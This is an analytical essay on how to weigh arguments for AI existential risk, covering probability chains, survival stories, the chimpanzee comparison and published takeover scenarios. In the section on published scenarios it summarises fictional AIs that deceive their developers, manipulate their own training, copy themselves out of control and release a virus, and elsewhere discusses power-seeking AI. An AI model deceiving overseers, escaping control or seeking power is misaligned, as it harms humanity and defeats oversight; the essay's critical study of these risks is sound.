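A forecaster also needs to know more of the path to an outcome when making a stronger claim about it. Leonardo da Vinci correctly inferred from birds that flight was possible, even though successful aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Human brains similarly suggest that intelligence is physically possible, and nothing suggests that they are the best possible design. That's a good argument that superintelligence could exist and a reason for some caution, but it gives little support to a claim that extinction is more than 80% likely this century.

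#### What the chess example assumes

The beginner knows that Stockfish is stronger than she is, that it is playing to win, and that one player's win is the other's loss. A superintelligence is stronger than people by definition, although a sceptic may doubt that anyone will build one. Even if someone does, the other two assumptions are in dispute. A superintelligence might not have goals of its own, or its goals might not require people to lose. "Winning" could mean that it gets more resources than people do, or that it kills everyone. There may also be many AI systems and many groups of people, with alliances that include both.

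Chess players start with equal forces, but a much weaker player can beat a stronger one if she starts with enough extra pieces. People currently have a similar advantage because they control the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. So the chess example supports the claim that if a much more capable agent is working against people, and their head start isn't too large, they should expect to lose even if they can't foresee how.

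A related reply is that a less capable agent can't list a more capable agent's options, any more than a chimpanzee could have forecast a rifle. Nielsen quotes the writer Vernor Vinge's description of an "opaque wall across the future". This is a good reason not to take comfort from a group's failure to think of a route to catastrophe. But we can't infer what an agent would choose from the fact that we don't know its options. Nielsen also notes that some limits apply to any agent, including those from physics, economics and computational complexity.

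### Adding details and adding routes

A detailed scenario is always less probable than the general claim it illustrates. If $A$ is "AI causes an existential catastrophe" and $B$ is "it does so with an engineered virus", then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

Adding detail to a scenario can make people judge it more probable, even though it can't make the scenario more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion supplies a cause for the suspension, which makes the story easier to believe. Tversky and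 Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

So the scenario a sceptic asks for may persuade people for bad reasons. The sceptic may also correctly judge the scenario very improbable and wrongly conclude that the general claim is improbable too.

Lists can also mislead. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when someone breaks it into parts. For example, their estimates for death from heart disease, cancer and any other natural cause add up to more than their single estimate for death from "natural causes". So a concerned writer who lists ten ways AI could kill people may raise a reader's estimate without providing new information, and a sceptic who lists ten ways to prevent it may lower it.

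The arithmetic depends on how the items on the list are connected. Suppose catastrophe requires five steps, each with an 80% probability given the ones before it. The total is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

Every step is probable, but the catastrophe as a whole probably doesn't happen. Now suppose instead that there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 3%. The probability that at least one of them happens is

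$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%.$$

Each route is improbable, but together they pose a serious danger. A sceptic who reasonably dismissed each one because it was only 3% likely would miss a combined risk of one in four.

The word "independent" matters a great deal. Suppose all ten routes work only if AI systems can first get out of their developers' control, and that this has a probability of 10%. Then the total can't exceed 10%, however many routes anyone adds. If each route still has an overall probability of 3%, it must have a probability of 30% once the systems are out of control, and the total is

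$$0.1 \times \left(1 - 0.7^{10}\right) \approx 9.7\%.$$

At that point, more routes make almost no difference, and the discussion should move to the 10%.

#### Carlsmith and Soares

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a step-by-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities, and gave each step a probability by 2070, assuming the earlier ones:

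- it becomes feasible to build such systems (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%);
- it is much harder to make systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to make ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%);
- some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results (65%);
- this grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%);
- the loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

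The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in the other direction, that survival is what requires many things to go right. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the probability of ruin within current lifetimes above 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Soares complained that people took his view to depend on a precise series of events leading to catastrophe. For humanity to survive, he thinks, at least one leading organisation must know a deployment plan that would protect the world, and governments must not get in its way. Its researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, its managers must tell real solutions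 from fake ones under great time pressure, and the team must not leak the technology. Failure at any one of several such points may be enough for ruin.

Both arguments can describe the same world. Roughly, ruin requires that somebody builds a dangerous system and that people fail to stop it. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of conditions like these, while Soares mostly considers the many ways people could fail to stop it. Each of Carlsmith's conditions also covers many scenarios, because "some deployed systems seek power" doesn't specify which systems or how. We therefore learn more by asking whether every route to ruin requires the same few conditions, and how probable those conditions are, than by calling the argument "conjunctive" or "disjunctive".

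Soares concedes that he can't simply multiply the chances of clearing each hurdle. Good technical solutions might make up for poor organisation, and success at one problem is evidence of competence that would help with others. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are ten hurdles, and a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be competent. A competent humanity clears each hurdle with a probability of 95%, and an incompetent one with 50%. The average chance of clearing a given hurdle is 54.5%, and multiplying that figure by itself ten times gives a survival probability of about 0.2%. The correct calculation is

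$$0.1 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 6\%.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the case in which humanity is competent. Soares accepts the point and says he would change his mind if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His pessimism rests largely on the judgement that humanity won't handle AGI competently, for which he cites the US government's response to COVID-19. A longer list of hurdles therefore doesn't add much to his case.

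A commenter who writes as titotal found another shared condition. Soares's list depends on the unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the probability of that is 20%, the risk from early rogue systems can't be higher than 20%. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that humans are poor at science and mathematics compared with what is possible. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and in about 72 hours surpassed what people had learned in 2,500 years. He called this a strong hint, not a proof. It is a weaker hint for fields where a system has to run slow physical experiments, because AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself under fixed rules.

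MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives another argument for the same premise. An AI that is good at science and engineering might outperform people through speed, mathematical ability, or several other advantages, and any one of them could be enough. This seems a fair use of a disjunctive argument, but it supports only the claim that AI would outperform people. Showing that AI would turn against them requires a separate argument.

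### Asking sceptics for their scenarios

A concerned person can also ask a sceptic for detailed scenarios. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 99% chance that things go some other way, and she can ask what those other ways are. She can also ask what makes up the 1%. If the sceptic has considered only one kind of disaster, the estimate is probably too low.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explicitly put the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising arguments that it won't. They describe four survival stories and give a difficulty for each.

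- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. The difficulty is that AI has improved quickly, with a lot of money and talent behind it.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. Everyone would have to agree, although each developer gains by continuing.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. Competition for resources, and human plans to control the systems, could put their goals in conflict with ours.
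- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals. Every safety measure can fail, and even small risks add up over time.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If $s_i$ is the probability that story $i$ succeeds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4).$$

Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of numbers.

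| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Small disagreements about each story multiply, which may help explain why estimates of the risk vary so much. Cappelen and colleagues think that the difficulties rule out the strong optimist's numbers. They add that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, anyone who puts the risk below 5% must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance.

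The method is useful for examining the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study. Most of them couldn't rely on a technical plateau, given their 90% forecast that AI would surpass people by 2100. If catastrophe can happen only if AI surpasses people, their 0.12% forecast of catastrophe implies about a 0.13% chance, or one in 750, that all the other protections fail. That is a confident claim, though less so if AI surpasses people only shortly before 2100.

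However, the framework doesn't justify a high estimate by itself, and it is surprisingly favourable to sceptics. As in the default-success reasoning that Teshi described, someone who answers 50% at all four steps ends up at 6%. If they split the four stories into eight and still answer 50% for each, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The estimate depends heavily on the number of stories, just as it did on the number of hurdles for Soares.

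Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of a few thousand years, and their argument against oversight relies on it. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 95% over 3,000 years but only about 7% over 75, so their figures aren't comparable with forecasts for 2100. The risk also might not stay constant, because people could pass through a dangerous period and come out of it much safer.

In a reply to the paper, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, notes that most debates begin with the assumption that humanity survives and turn to how it might die, whereas this one begins with the assumption that powerful AI destroys humanity and turns to what might save it. She finds the change refreshing and thinks it helps to divide up the possibilities. But the assumption isn't evidence that AI would destroy humanity. In another reply, Rory Svarc of Arb Research objects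 that the paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Nation-states often have conflicting goals but mostly don't destroy one another. Someone who agrees with Svarc could give alignment a 95% chance and each of the other stories 50%, which would bring the risk down to about 0.6%.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also puts the burden of proof on those who claim safety. Navaie wants researchers to scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false, because some failures would be irreversible. Aircraft designers follow a similar rule when they aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie doesn't propose such a figure for AI, since nobody has the base rates to support one. Neither his rule nor Stuart Russell's proposal to the Senate is evidence that any system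 is dangerous.

### How little a warning can assume

Another way to answer the demand for a detailed scenario is to assume as little as possible. Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) makes a case for concern that doesn't depend on whether AI systems have goals, how fast they improve, or whether there is one of them or many.

Flint observes that every powerful system so far has needed people to run it. If all the judges, lawyers and clerks vanished, the courts would stop, and Google's search engine would eventually stop without the people who maintain its data centres and power supplies. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that run without people. People are good at gradually improving things they can tinker with, but they have never been able to tinker with human minds. Once a powerful system has no human parts, people can improve all of it, so human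 power should increase within years or decades. According to Flint, quick increases in human power have tended to raise existential risk, which is much higher now than it was a few thousand years ago, even leaving AI aside. He adds that companies were releasing AI at about the speed that ordinary economic incentives would produce, which suggests that nobody had coordinated on a safer speed.

This argument avoids most of the usual objections. A sceptic who thinks software can't want anything could accept all of it, because the danger might come from what people do with their new power. But it supports much less than Soares claims, since it gives no probability and doesn't show that people would lose control. The historical step rests on few cases, because most of the increase in existential risk that Flint has in mind presumably comes from a handful of technologies such as nuclear weapons.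 Flint accepts that some increases in power have reduced the risk.

*The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is even shorter. It argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Even without a detailed scenario to dispute, a commenter disagreed about the prior, objecting that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the probability for any particular decade should start very low.

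### The scenarios that authors published anyway

Some concerned writers have published the detailed scenarios that sceptics asked for. In *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, each AI model helps to build and align a more powerful successor that may be less trustworthy. Eventually, Agent 4 deceives its developers and makes sure that Agent 5 is even further from what they wanted. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from the same year, an AI named Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself out of its developers' control and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to the physical world. It uses these to become more intelligent, and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

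Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses both in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of systems inside believable companies and government agencies. He doesn't think anyone can fully rule out the *AI 2027* scenario, but he considers it less likely after the experience of recent years and expects people to see warning signs if they are heading towards it. If AI turns out very badly, he guesses it will be a "hot mess", in which many causes combine and no single event is to blame.

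Barak's response shows that a published scenario can help readers identify the parts they doubt, which in his case include the sudden jump. The scenario didn't persuade him that its story will happen, and it shouldn't have, since any story that specific is improbable. He rejects Sable as unrealistic but still takes a bad outcome seriously.

Barak also describes the main risk in *AI 2027* as a mechanism, without any characters or scenario. If AI systems take over more and more of the work of developing AI, their misalignment will change continuously as they improve themselves. It would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly constant, so it will either grow or shrink. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says this remains to be seen. This gives both sides a definite question to investigate, which is the direction of that change.

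Nielsen has also tried out a scenario, in which a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help it start a pandemic. He wrote it to see how the argument develops, not to convince anyone. He imagines a sceptic objecting that developers will train the system to refuse, that a virus that dangerous may not be possible, and that nobody wants to end the world. Nielsen answers that people can remove the safeguards cheaply, that nature already has viruses with each of the dangerous properties, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did try to bring about an apocalypse. He most respects the objection that governments and other institutions would notice smaller problems first and respond, with help from AI. He thinks this works well in the short run but relies on AI's abilities improving slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

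Nielsen believes that the best-known scenario, in which an AI escapes human control, has somewhat weakened the case for concern. People who find it implausible dismiss existential risk altogether, even though someone could use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to cause a disaster. He says that much writing on the subject is overconfident and sometimes presents a plausible story as fact.

### Which claims need a mechanism

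Writers who warn about superintelligence need to explain why having a head start wouldn't protect people, but they don't need to know what weapon it would use or in what year. An AI system wouldn't necessarily have to escape to gain control of important things, because people might give it that control for profit or military advantage. Nielsen notes that people already hand dangerous decisions to machines: trading algorithms contributed to a crash in 2010 that wiped out more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and the Soviet Union designed a system to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders died.

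The claim that a superintelligence would work against people most needs a mechanism, because the chess example assumes it. Concerned writers have to explain how training would produce goals that conflict with human survival, why this would happen often enough to matter, and why developers wouldn't notice and correct the problem in time, since people often correct problems with new technologies. The higher the probability they claim, the more alternatives they have to rule out. Flint needs very little explanation because he claims only that people should be concerned, but Soares's 90% requires a good reason to think that nearly every way of surviving fails.

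Sceptics who are very confident also need mechanisms. Someone who expects oversight to work should be able to say how people would check a system more capable than they are, and someone who expects the system's goals to be harmless should say what would make them so. A sceptic who relies instead on humanity's long record of survival doesn't need a mechanism, but does need a reason to think the record still applies.

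Early climate science had a similar dispute. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the planet because they trusted different simple models. Scientists began to develop satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s, and broad agreement came in the 1980s and 1990s, after much observation and improvement. A more vivid story about the weather in the year 2000 wouldn't have settled their dispute. Nielsen thinks that arguments about superintelligence are still at the stage of simple models, and may be harder to improve because a superintelligence, unlike the climate, can make plans.

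## What the comparison with chimpanzees shows and where it fails

Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their survival in the wild now depends mostly on what humans do. Many writers concerned about AI risk start with this fact because it seems to show, without a detailed scenario, what happens to a species when a more capable one appears. Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting study also started with it.

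The idea that machines might overtake people as one species overtakes another is older than computers. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in a newspaper letter that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Two years later he tried out a friendlier view, in which machines are extensions of the human body, and he returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk. He argued that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

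Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* says gorillas are in an awkward position because their ancestors gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance, about ten million years ago. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects several other versions of the comparison. In one from 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says chimpanzees haven't switched humanity off because humans can foresee threats and plan around them, which a superintelligence could do much better.

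The researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its current name. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he wrote that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better at those tasks and don't want to obey, he argued, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduced this to a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species, and the conclusion "That's scary." He says the logic is very far from airtight, but he often uses something like it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

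### The argument written out

In slightly simplified form, the version from AI Impacts runs as follows:

1. Humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because they have better cognitive abilities than other animals.
2. Therefore, if some other "species" surpasses humans in these abilities, it will take control of the future from them, and most of the future's value will disappear.
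3. AI will become that species.

The "therefore" is hasty because it turns an explanation of one species' success into a rule about every more capable agent. The first premise also gives no support to the claim about value, since it is only about who is in control.

Ngo's own, more careful version defends only a "significant chance" that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future. His conclusion ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming those listed before it are true. He is most confident that people will build such systems, and next that misaligned ones would gain control. He is less sure that the goals would conflict, and least sure that the systems would have large-scale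 goals. The comparison with other animals mostly supports the claim about gaining control and gives little support to the two claims about goals, in which Ngo is least confident.

People also use chimpanzees to make two different points, and someone can accept either one and reject the other. The first is that control tends to go to the more capable agent. The second is that no chimpanzee could have predicted what humans would do, so perhaps people can't predict what a superintelligence would do.

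### What happened to the other species

Estimates of the wild chimpanzee population range from about 170,000 to 300,000, so there are more than 25,000 people for each chimpanzee. The western subspecies declined by about 80% between 1990 and 2014. Ebola has killed many chimpanzees, and people clear the forests where they live, hunt them for meat and pass on diseases, though hardly anyone involved wanted to get rid of them.

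Other hominins (the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives) did worse than chimpanzees. Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo erectus* and the small-brained *Homo naledi* were all alive about 300,000 years ago, around the time of the oldest fossils that researchers usually assign to *Homo sapiens*, and all are now extinct. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Researchers disagree about the reasons, which may include competition, violence, disease, a changing climate and inbreeding in small populations. Modern humans also absorbed some Neanderthals, and most people with ancestry outside Africa carry 1–2% Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and it isn't clear that Neanderthals were less intelligent, so this may not be a case of a more intelligent species winning.

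Roughly two thirds of the genera of land animals weighing over 44 kg died out, mostly between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Africa lost about a fifth of these genera, Eurasia about a third, North America around 70%, and South America and Australia over 80%. Those who blame humans point out that the extinctions came at different times on different continents, often after people arrived, and that the same kinds of animals had survived many earlier swings in climate. Africa's animals had evolved alongside hominins and may have been warier of them. Those who blame the climate reply that people spread through the Americas around the end of the last ice age, which makes the two causes hard to separate, and that Australia has very little direct evidence of people killing the extinct animals. Many researchers think both causes contributed, in proportions that differ from place to place.

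After humans spread, a great many other species lost land, declined or went extinct, usually as a side effect of people getting food and space. This is a weaker claim than "the more intelligent species wins", but the record supports it. How much of the damage humans caused is uncertain for the oldest cases and fairly clear for chimpanzees.

### A chimpanzee with perfect records

A chimpanzee 300,000 years ago that could reason about probabilities and had a complete record of chimpanzee history would sensibly predict that the next 300,000 years would be much like the past. Its record would include leopards, disease, bad fruit seasons, raids by neighbouring groups, forests that shrank and grew back as the climate changed, and occasional meetings with upright apes that carried sharp stones. By then hominins had been making stone tools for over two million years, and chimpanzees were still doing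 well.

That prediction would have held up well. If the chimpanzee's descendants had predicted every thousand years that humans would do chimpanzees no serious harm in the next thousand, they would have made about 300 forecasts and been wrong in perhaps the last few. A chimpanzee that warned about humans from the beginning would have looked foolish for almost the entire period. The correct forecasts would not have protected the chimpanzees, but a warning would also have had no practical use for most of that time.

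The forecaster would also lack the concepts to describe what was coming.

| Concept | What the chimpanzee knows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An animal that attacks | A logging road, or a visitor with a cough |
| Tool | A stick for fishing out termites | A rifle or a chainsaw, which people improved over generations |
| Group | Some dozens of familiar individuals | A company or a state made up of strangers |
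| Territory | Land that the group patrols | Land that a government allots to farmers or to a national park |

The chimpanzee couldn't have foreseen either the chainsaw or the national park, so its lack of concepts would have hidden good outcomes as well as bad ones. Humans have had the same problem. According to the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, people in the 18th century still argued about whether any species could go extinct, until the anatomist Georges Cuvier settled the matter with mammoth fossils.

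A chimpanzee trying to predict its species' future could have got some things right. It knows what chimpanzees need: a large area of forest with fruit in it, no unfamiliar diseases, and few enough killings for births to replace deaths (a female typically gives birth only once every five years or so). It could predict that losing the forest would be a disaster without knowing what a chainsaw was. Nothing in chimpanzee history pointed to a change, but hominin brains had roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and hominins had learned to use fire and had spread far beyond Africa. If the chimpanzee had studied its neighbours as well as its own past, it would have had some reason to be less sure that nothing would change, though it still couldn't have said when a change would come.

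This thought experiment is somewhat biased, because we choose the chimpanzee knowing that humans later took over the world. A mouse with perfect records, living near the ancestors of chimpanzees five million years ago, would also have predicted that its more intelligent neighbours would not take over the world, and it would have been right. The chimpanzee example shows that a long record without a takeover isn't sufficient grounds for confidence, but it doesn't show that such records usually mislead.

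Some writers think humans are in a far better position than chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people have abstract concepts that apply to any possible intelligence, while chimpanzees have none. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't understand anything abstractly. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam on a "Matrioshka brain", an imagined computer made from an entire solar system. Naam can work out how much computing it could do over the star's lifetime, and can say that the speed of light would delay messages between several such computers and that limited resources would probably lead to competition inside each one.

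This is a real difference, since chimpanzees couldn't debate about humans before humans took over. But Naam's calculations only give limits on what such a computer could do, and people would mostly want to know what it would do within those limits, including whether it would leave them the Earth. Economics and game theory can help answer that only if we know roughly what the agent wants and what its options are.

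### Elephants do not rule gnats

If intelligence alone gave a species control over others, we should see this among other animals too. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short post whose author admits to being underinformed, points out that lions and leopards live alongside chimpanzees and quite often kill them. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and gnats. So humans seem to be the only case of a more intelligent animal taking control of nearly everything.

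Differences in intelligence between people don't show a strong effect on power either. Grace (2022) reports in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly \$6,000 to \$18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies, trust and social standing all help people gain power, and an AI system might begin with little of them.

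The post suggests that humans crossed a threshold, that animals past it beat animals that haven't reached it, and that differences in intelligence matter much less among animals below it. On this reading, the chimpanzee case is a reason to worry only if there is another threshold above us. The post calls that an open question, and its author has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that there is one.

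But a second threshold may not be necessary. Ngo claims that AI systems will become better than humans at the particular tasks by which humans maintain control, such as coordinating societies and deploying technology, not that intelligence in general brings control. Elephants are no better than gnats at those tasks, because neither can do them at all. A calculator, which AI Impacts offers as another counterexample, is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't coordinate societies or deploy technology. If an AI system could do everything that put humans past the threshold, and do it much better, we could learn little about it from comparing elephants with gnats.

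This reply answers the objection about elephants but leaves the argument with less evidence. No other animal has crossed the threshold, except perhaps our closest extinct relatives, so we have no example of what happens when one agent with language and technology meets another that is far better at using them.

### A step that happens only once

Vinding goes further and argues that nothing can repeat the step from chimpanzees to modern humans. Humans have symbolic language that can express complex ideas, and they improve on the technology of earlier generations. Chimpanzees have essentially neither, so he calls these zero-to-one differences. Humanity can go from having no physics to having physics only once, and someone who already predicts the motion of the planets accurately can only predict it a little more accurately. Humanity also went from using only the energy people got from food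 to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and an AI could only increase that amount.

He uses chess to argue that humans are also closer to the top than people assume. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results against each other, an early beginner has a rating of around 300, the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. Carlsen is therefore about 2,580 points above the beginner but only about 720 below the best possible play. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, and by the end they had about a million times more computing power. This is evidence against the popular picture in which a village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side and a superintelligence is far above them both.

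However, the same ratings show how little extra ability an opponent needs. If two players' ratings differ by $d$ points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}.$$

With $d = 718$, the expected score is about 1.6%, so the highest-rated human in history would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the best possible machine. The range of skill above the best human may be small compared with the range below, yet still large enough for humans to lose almost every time.

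Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one game. In tic-tac-toe, nothing can play better than a competent adult, and Grace thinks the same is nearly true of designing forks. She expects more room to outperform humans in competitive tasks, where an agent only has to be better than its opponent, and in tasks limited by thinking speed. She guesses that there is a lot of room overall, but says that if there weren't, it might be because uncertainty about the world would defeat any plan much more complicated than today's. That possibility seems a better argument for sceptics than the chess ratings.

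Another problem with the zero-to-one argument is that a species may not be able to recognize which abilities it lacks entirely. A chimpanzee that knew about its own alarm calls and termite sticks might have concluded that communication and tools already existed and that anything further would be a refinement. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* proposed some abilities that humans lack and AI systems could have. For example, a program could copy itself in minutes with everything it had learned, whereas a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train and then dies. It is hard to say in advance whether this is a new kind of ability or just a faster version of teaching. The post tentatively suggests that improving an ability matters less than having it at all.

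Vinding mainly disputes a narrower claim than the second species argument. He thinks the analogy leads people to expect a single AI to become vastly more capable in a sudden local jump, and to neglect culture and institutions. He says he isn't arguing for complacency about AI. Someone could agree with him and still expect people to lose control gradually to many AI systems, none of which took a zero-to-one step.

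### Did brains or societies make humans powerful?

Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but a person alone in the wild is not impressive. *How Smart Am I, Really?*, in the Pagosa Daily Post, quotes the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as saying that if he stranded you and a chimpanzee on a desert island, he would bet on the chimpanzee surviving longer. Chimpanzees also beat humans at some tests of working memory. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know what the locals had learned over generations.

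Grace illustrates the point with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who can spend her whole day fetching water. Bob is an average American of this century who can order drinks from across an ocean. Bob is more powerful because he inherits what millions of other people worked out, and because banks and instant messaging help him coordinate with strangers. Someone as intelligent as Alice, working alone, would achieve almost nothing, or in Grace's words, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

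If she is right, an AI system somewhat more intelligent than a person shouldn't be able to outdo humanity on its own. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, among them. An AI system that did the work of two of those workers would add 0.002% to the project's workforce, and matching the whole project would take 50,000 copies.

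The culture objection doesn't clearly favour sceptics, because people can make those copies. Turing expected machines to take control because they wouldn't die and could learn from each other, and both reasons are about accumulating knowledge. AI systems can also read much of what humanity has written. Grace's best guess is that they would absorb this knowledge and coordinate better than humans do, so they may be in a stronger position than comparing brains alone suggests. Summerfield's joke about the island was part of a warning about AI systems interacting with each other.

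Copies of one AI system might not form a society. Some knowledge isn't written down, because people learn it by working alongside others or build it into a factory. Fifty thousand copies might all make the same mistake. And Bob's power depends on his rights, his wages and other people's trust, all of which humans could refuse to give to AI systems. Grace thinks AI systems might do most of their work for human owners, adding to shared knowledge and receiving little in return. That would slow any loss of control, provided that people kept refusing to give AI systems more authority even when doing so was profitable.

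The dispute also depends on how long humans have been dominant. A commenter on the forum post quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years and that strongly empowering technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. But if hunters caused many large-animal extinctions, people with spears, fire and modest-sized groups were already much more powerful than chimpanzees tens of thousands of years ago. They still relied on culture, but on far less of it than Bob has.

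### Chimpanzees did not build humans

Carlsmith thinks the comparison's most important weakness is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. People, by contrast, choose how to train AI systems, test them, and decide which ones to release, and they can start while the systems are still weak. If chimpanzees had been able to do the same with early hominins, they might be much better off today.

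Domestication shows that steering can work. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into dogs by keeping and breeding the animals they could live with. But the people were more capable than the wolves throughout, and could tell quite well whether a dog was friendly. The builders of a superintelligence would have to judge something that understood the test better than they did. Selection acts only on what the selector can see, so if chimpanzees had controlled which hominins could breed, and had favoured those that shared fruit, they might have ended up with generous humans, or with humans who shared fruit only when a chimpanzee was watching.

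Selecting for an outcome may not produce agents that pursue it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and invented contraception to avoid pregnancy. Carlsmith finds comparisons between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering for this reason, but treats whether people's control over training will be good enough as a separate question.

In other ways, building AI makes the human position worse than the chimpanzees'. Developers try to make AI systems better at exactly the tasks that keep people in charge, such as strategy and engineering, and customers pay for the improvements. No chimpanzee tried to do this for hominins. Chimpanzees also never handed tasks or decisions over to hominins, as people can with AI systems. So although designing AI systems gives people a means of protection that chimpanzees lacked, the sceptic still has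 to argue that people will use it well.

### Can there be a takeover without a drive to dominate?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that the comparison confuses intelligence with ambition. They say intelligence became tied to dominance in our ancestors because they were often violent primates who competed for rank. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but doesn't create a desire to rule. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct, and argue that an AI's intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

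Ngo partly agrees. He says humans succeeded because of a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence, and that his own arguments about AI goals may be too anthropomorphic. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI system has human motives just because it is intelligent.

But humans can harm chimpanzees without wanting to dominate them. Farmers who clear a forest want a field, and they needn't have any interest in ruling over the chimpanzees that live there. An AI system could do similar damage to people while pursuing an unrelated goal, if that goal required enough land, energy or money. Carlsmith adds that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well would have a reason to gain power even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

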